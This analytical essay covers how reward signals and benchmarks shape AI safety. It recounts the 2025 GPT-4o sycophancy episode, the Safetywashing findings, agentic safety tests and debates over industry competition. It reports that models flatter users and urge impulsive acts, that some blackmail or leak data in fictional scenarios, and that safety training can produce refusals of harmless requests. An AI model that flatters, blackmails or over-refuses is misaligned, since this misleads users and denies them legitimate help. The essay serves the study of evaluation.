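In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT, then withdrew it because it made the model sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

OpenAI trains its models by reinforcement learning on a weighted mixture of reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. The update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI believes that this signal and several other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

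An invented example shows how a change in weights can do this. A user asks about a bad business plan. The main signal scores an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while the signal from users scores them 0.4 and 0.9. If the main signal has 80% of the weight, the honest answer scores higher overall, 0.72 to 0.58. If the two signals have equal weight, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.70 to 0.60, and training makes answers like it more likely.

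Before launch, the new version did well on OpenAI's evaluations, which covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though their comments were more about tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time and had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but its launch process included no test for sycophancy. The company had to choose between the favourable results and the unease of a few testers, and it launched the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

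The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong and changed the model's system prompt. On Monday it began restoring the previous version. It then added sycophancy tests to its launch process. It also committed to blocking a launch over issues such as deception or personality, even when user tests look good and the only evidence against the model is the testers' judgement.

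This is good evidence that developers can favour scored qualities over unscored ones, because OpenAI knew of the risk and had people who sensed a problem, yet relied on the numbers. It is weaker evidence against capability benchmarks in particular. The misleading measure was users' approval, which resembles the reward models in Gao and colleagues' experiments more than a mathematics test. OpenAI also published no figures, so outsiders can't tell how much each change contributed. Its first explanation, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was only that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

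### Safety scores that follow capability

Giving safety its own score may not solve this problem, because that score may also measure capability. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested for this with the same statistics that researchers use to find a general factor. Their capability score was the first principal component of 26 chat models' scores on 12 capability benchmarks, such as MMLU and GSM8K, and it accounted for about 71% of the variance.

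Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, with every safety score arranged so that higher meant safer, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. If two rankings of five models differ only because first and second place are swapped, and so are fourth and fifth, the correlation is 0.8. For comparison, capability benchmarks correlated with the capability score or with each other at about 0.68 on average. The researchers treated any correlation below 0.40 as low.

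| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 0.33 |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to defeat safeguards | −0.31 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful and power-seeking choices in text games | −0.50 |
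| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

A developer could raise its scores on the first three tests just by training a larger model, then present the gain as progress in safety. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing, and found that around half of the safety benchmarks were open to it. More capable models did worse on sycophancy, so ordinary gains in capability would not have prevented the GPT-4o episode.

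The sign of a correlation matters as well as its size. WMDP scores correlate with capability even more strongly than ETHICS scores do, but they get worse as capability rises, because a model that knows more biology also knows more dangerous biology. A developer can't improve the WMDP score by making the model more capable, so Ren and colleagues consider the test safe from misuse. A correlation near zero doesn't prove that a test is good, since random scores would also produce one.

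Two metrics for the same property can give different results. Calibration is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, and researchers often measure it with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the model's confidence and the outcome. Lower scores are better. The score is the sum of the calibration error and a second term that shrinks as the model becomes more accurate. A model that is right 60% of the time and always states 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its Brier score is 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24. A model that is right 90% of the time and always states 90% confidence is equally well calibrated, but its score is 0.09. Across language models, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy on MMLU, while calibration error alone had a correlation of 0.20.

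The "around half" figure depends on what counts as a safety benchmark. Ren and colleagues included GPQA, the graduate science test that developers normally report as a measure of capability, because its creators had suggested it for experiments on supervising stronger models. They also used Chatbot Arena as a test of alignment, meaning how well a model follows people's goals, though a vote for the better of two answers measures that very loosely. A stricter list might have produced a lower share.

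A measure that tracks capability can still matter. Someone who asks a chatbot about a medicine is safer with a model that repeats fewer misconceptions, whatever made it improve. Even if scores correlate with capability across models, researchers can still train one model in two ways and show that one method makes it more truthful. Ren and colleagues largely accept the first point, but they think safety researchers should work on problems that making models larger won't solve. They answer the second by saying that developers ignore such rules about how to use a benchmark. For example, they say Google DeepMind has reported part of a bias test as a safety result, although the test's creators included that part only as a contrast.

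Newer tests, which focus on how models behave as agents, give less support to the idea that safety improves with capability. *PropensityBench* (2025) found a correlation of only about 0.10 between a model's Chatbot Arena rating and its tendency to behave safely. In *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), which covers human rights in everyday life, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability, but its average score for avoiding harm was slightly lower. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.61 higher than Gemini 3 Flash on capability and 0.11 higher on harm avoidance.

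Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, combined MMLU and GPQA scores into a measure of knowledge for models from 2024 and 2025. Its correlation with success at customer-service tasks was 0.60. Its correlation with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios was −0.44 across 21 models, but this shrank to −0.16 when the researchers extended the comparison to 40. The −0.44 could therefore be an accident of which 21 models they tested, and neither negative correlation is evidence that knowledge made models behave better.

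A model's developer mattered more than its knowledge. After Wang and colleagues adjusted for knowledge, differences between companies were associated with about a third of the variation in the models' ranking on the blackmail and leak scenarios, and more than half on resistance to jailbreaks (prompts written to defeat a model's safeguards). The study can't identify the cause, and each company contributed few models. But the results suggest that safety doesn't simply follow capability, because models with similar knowledge behaved differently across companies.

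### The argument against AGI as a goal

Safety tests can only influence development if somebody has a reason to do well on them. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, argue that the field's pursuit of AGI works against this. Researchers disagree about what AGI is, so the shared term creates a false impression that they agree on a goal. A vague goal also makes claims of progress hard to refute.

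Blili-Hamelin and colleagues use the term "goal lottery" for cases where money, reputation and luck decide what researchers pursue. Their main examples are OpenAI's definition of AGI by economic value and the chase for top scores on popular benchmarks. They say this chase continues because it is rewarded, although benchmarks are poor guides to how models perform in use. They add that calling a tool "general" lets its makers put off deciding what it is for. They doubt that Chollet's ARC tests help, because news coverage turns each new version into another contest for the top score.

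The paper proposes that researchers set specific goals, pursue several of them by different methods, and involve more disciplines and communities in choosing them. A specific goal might be a hospital system that catches more dangerous drug combinations without producing more false alarms, a result doctors and patients could check. If the field needs one unifying aim, the paper suggests "supporting and benefiting human beings". People disagree about what benefits human beings at least as much as they disagree about intelligence, so this aim would still be vague, but it would make researchers argue about benefits directly.

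The paper is persuasive about the confusion that the term AGI causes, but it overstates the case against benchmarks. Competition for top scores, which the paper says lacks engineering, scientific and societal justification, has helped produce models that solve open problems in mathematics. The paper's own account of how the field neglected deep learning for decades, partly because gatekeepers disliked it, also weakens its case, because the ImageNet benchmark helped end that neglect.

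### The case for general capability

People who favour pursuing general capability can point out that it serves many specific goals at once. A developer that improves a model's reasoning can help hospitals, schools and software companies without having to choose between them. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that he expects AI to be able to cure most major diseases within five to ten years. That is a forecast by someone who sells the technology, but the more modest claim that one capable model can help with many jobs is hard to dispute.

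Capability can also help a model do what people intend. A weak model may lose track of a long list of instructions, or misread a request that a stronger one would understand. The high correlation between capability and MT-Bench scores is consistent with this. That makes the result partly good news for users, even though Ren and colleagues see it as an opening for safetywashing. The benefit doesn't extend to cases where the user's wishes are the problem, such as a request for reassurance about a bad decision.

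Stronger models are useful for safety research too. Amodei thinks slowing development in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of the time could not act coherently as agents or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compares studying their alignment to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. Current models show the problems researchers need to study, and he now wants capability to advance more slowly so this research can keep up.

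### Competition and Anthropic's delay

A company can publish a capability score on the day it launches a model, and customers respond within days. They may need months to discover that a model gives dishonest advice, and some of the harm from an unsafe model falls on people who never bought it. Competition therefore rewards developers faster and more clearly for capability than for honesty or safety. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, calls the race for market share and investors' money "a recipe for the worst possible outcomes".

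Amodei agrees that commercial pressure can cause a race to the bottom, but he believes companies can also compete on safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. He says those companies then take much more interest in the practice. He offers no figures, and the method depends on skilled people being scarce enough to influence employers.

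The same essay, published on 30 November 2026, describes a bigger sacrifice. Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to better secure the model's parameters and improve its alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running finished models) to projects on alignment and related work. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable.

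Amodei calls a six-week pause in pretraining "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A comment under StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asks whether the delay is safetywashing. Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and have planned to spend those weeks on post-training anyway. A company can also still improve its existing models by reinforcement learning while pretraining is paused. The transfer of staff is harder to explain as part of a normal cycle, since some of those moved had been working on reinforcement learning.

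The delay counts against the claim that competition always makes companies put capability first. But it is one decision by one company, which Karpf described in September as winning the race, and a company that was behind might find it harder to give up six weeks. Amodei wants laws to require risk assessments, outside testing and limits on the speed of development, rather than relying on companies to restrain themselves. OpenAI's proposed limits based on text-prediction loss have a similar purpose. Karpf objects to the industry policing itself, which is an argument for such laws as long as the companies don't write them.

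### Scoring the neglected qualities

More published tests of honesty and safety would make it easier for buyers to reward them, and would have given OpenAI's testers a number to set against the favourable ones. They would also give developers something new to optimise. R-Judge, one of the benchmarks that Wang and colleagues examined, shows how badly a safety score can go wrong. A model reads 571 records of AI agents at work and labels each one safe or unsafe. The main score, F1, combines precision (the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are correct) with recall (the share of unsafe records that the model catches):

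F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

In the benchmark, 52.7% of the records are unsafe. A model that answers "unsafe" every time has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.527, so its F1 is 2 × 0.527/1.527, or 0.690. It outscores five of the 21 real models tested without judging any of the records. If the score were instead the average of the accuracy on safe records and the accuracy on unsafe records, this model would get 0.5, the same as guessing.

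AgentHarm, another of the four benchmarks, has a different weakness. It measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so an agent that tries and fails looks safer than one that succeeds. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, had the best AgentHarm score of the 18 models that Wang and colleagues compared, but on R-Judge it recognised only 4% of the harmless records as harmless.

Training a model to score well on one neglected quality can also harm another. Stanford HAI cites studies in which training for one aspect of responsible AI consistently made others worse, and improving safety sometimes reduced accuracy. A developer rewarded only for refusing dangerous requests could produce a model that also refuses harmless ones, so responses to both need to be scored together. Results from a fixed list of questions also may not hold for other prompts. On the AILuminate benchmark, several leading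 models were rated "Good" or "Very Good" for safety in ordinary use, but every model tested did worse when the prompts were deliberate attacks.

Ren and colleagues recommend that anyone who publishes a safety benchmark also report how strongly its scores correlate with capability, and that designers remove the part that capability explains, as measuring calibration error separately does. This would stop developers from passing off a larger model as a safer one, but they could still train on the safety test itself. A model trained this way could learn to contradict the obviously false statements in a sycophancy test and still give in to a user who pleads with it for an hour.

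How a developer uses a score therefore matters as much as how the test is built. A company could hold back a sycophancy test, as the Olmo team held back four of its benchmarks, and use it only to decide whether to launch. If the company adjusted a failing model until it passed, the test would become another training target and the company would need a new one. Hands-on testers are harder to optimise against, because they can change their questions and notice faults that nobody had listed. OpenAI had such testers in April 2025, but their doubts would have made a difference only if the company had been willing to delay a launch without numerical evidence to justify it.
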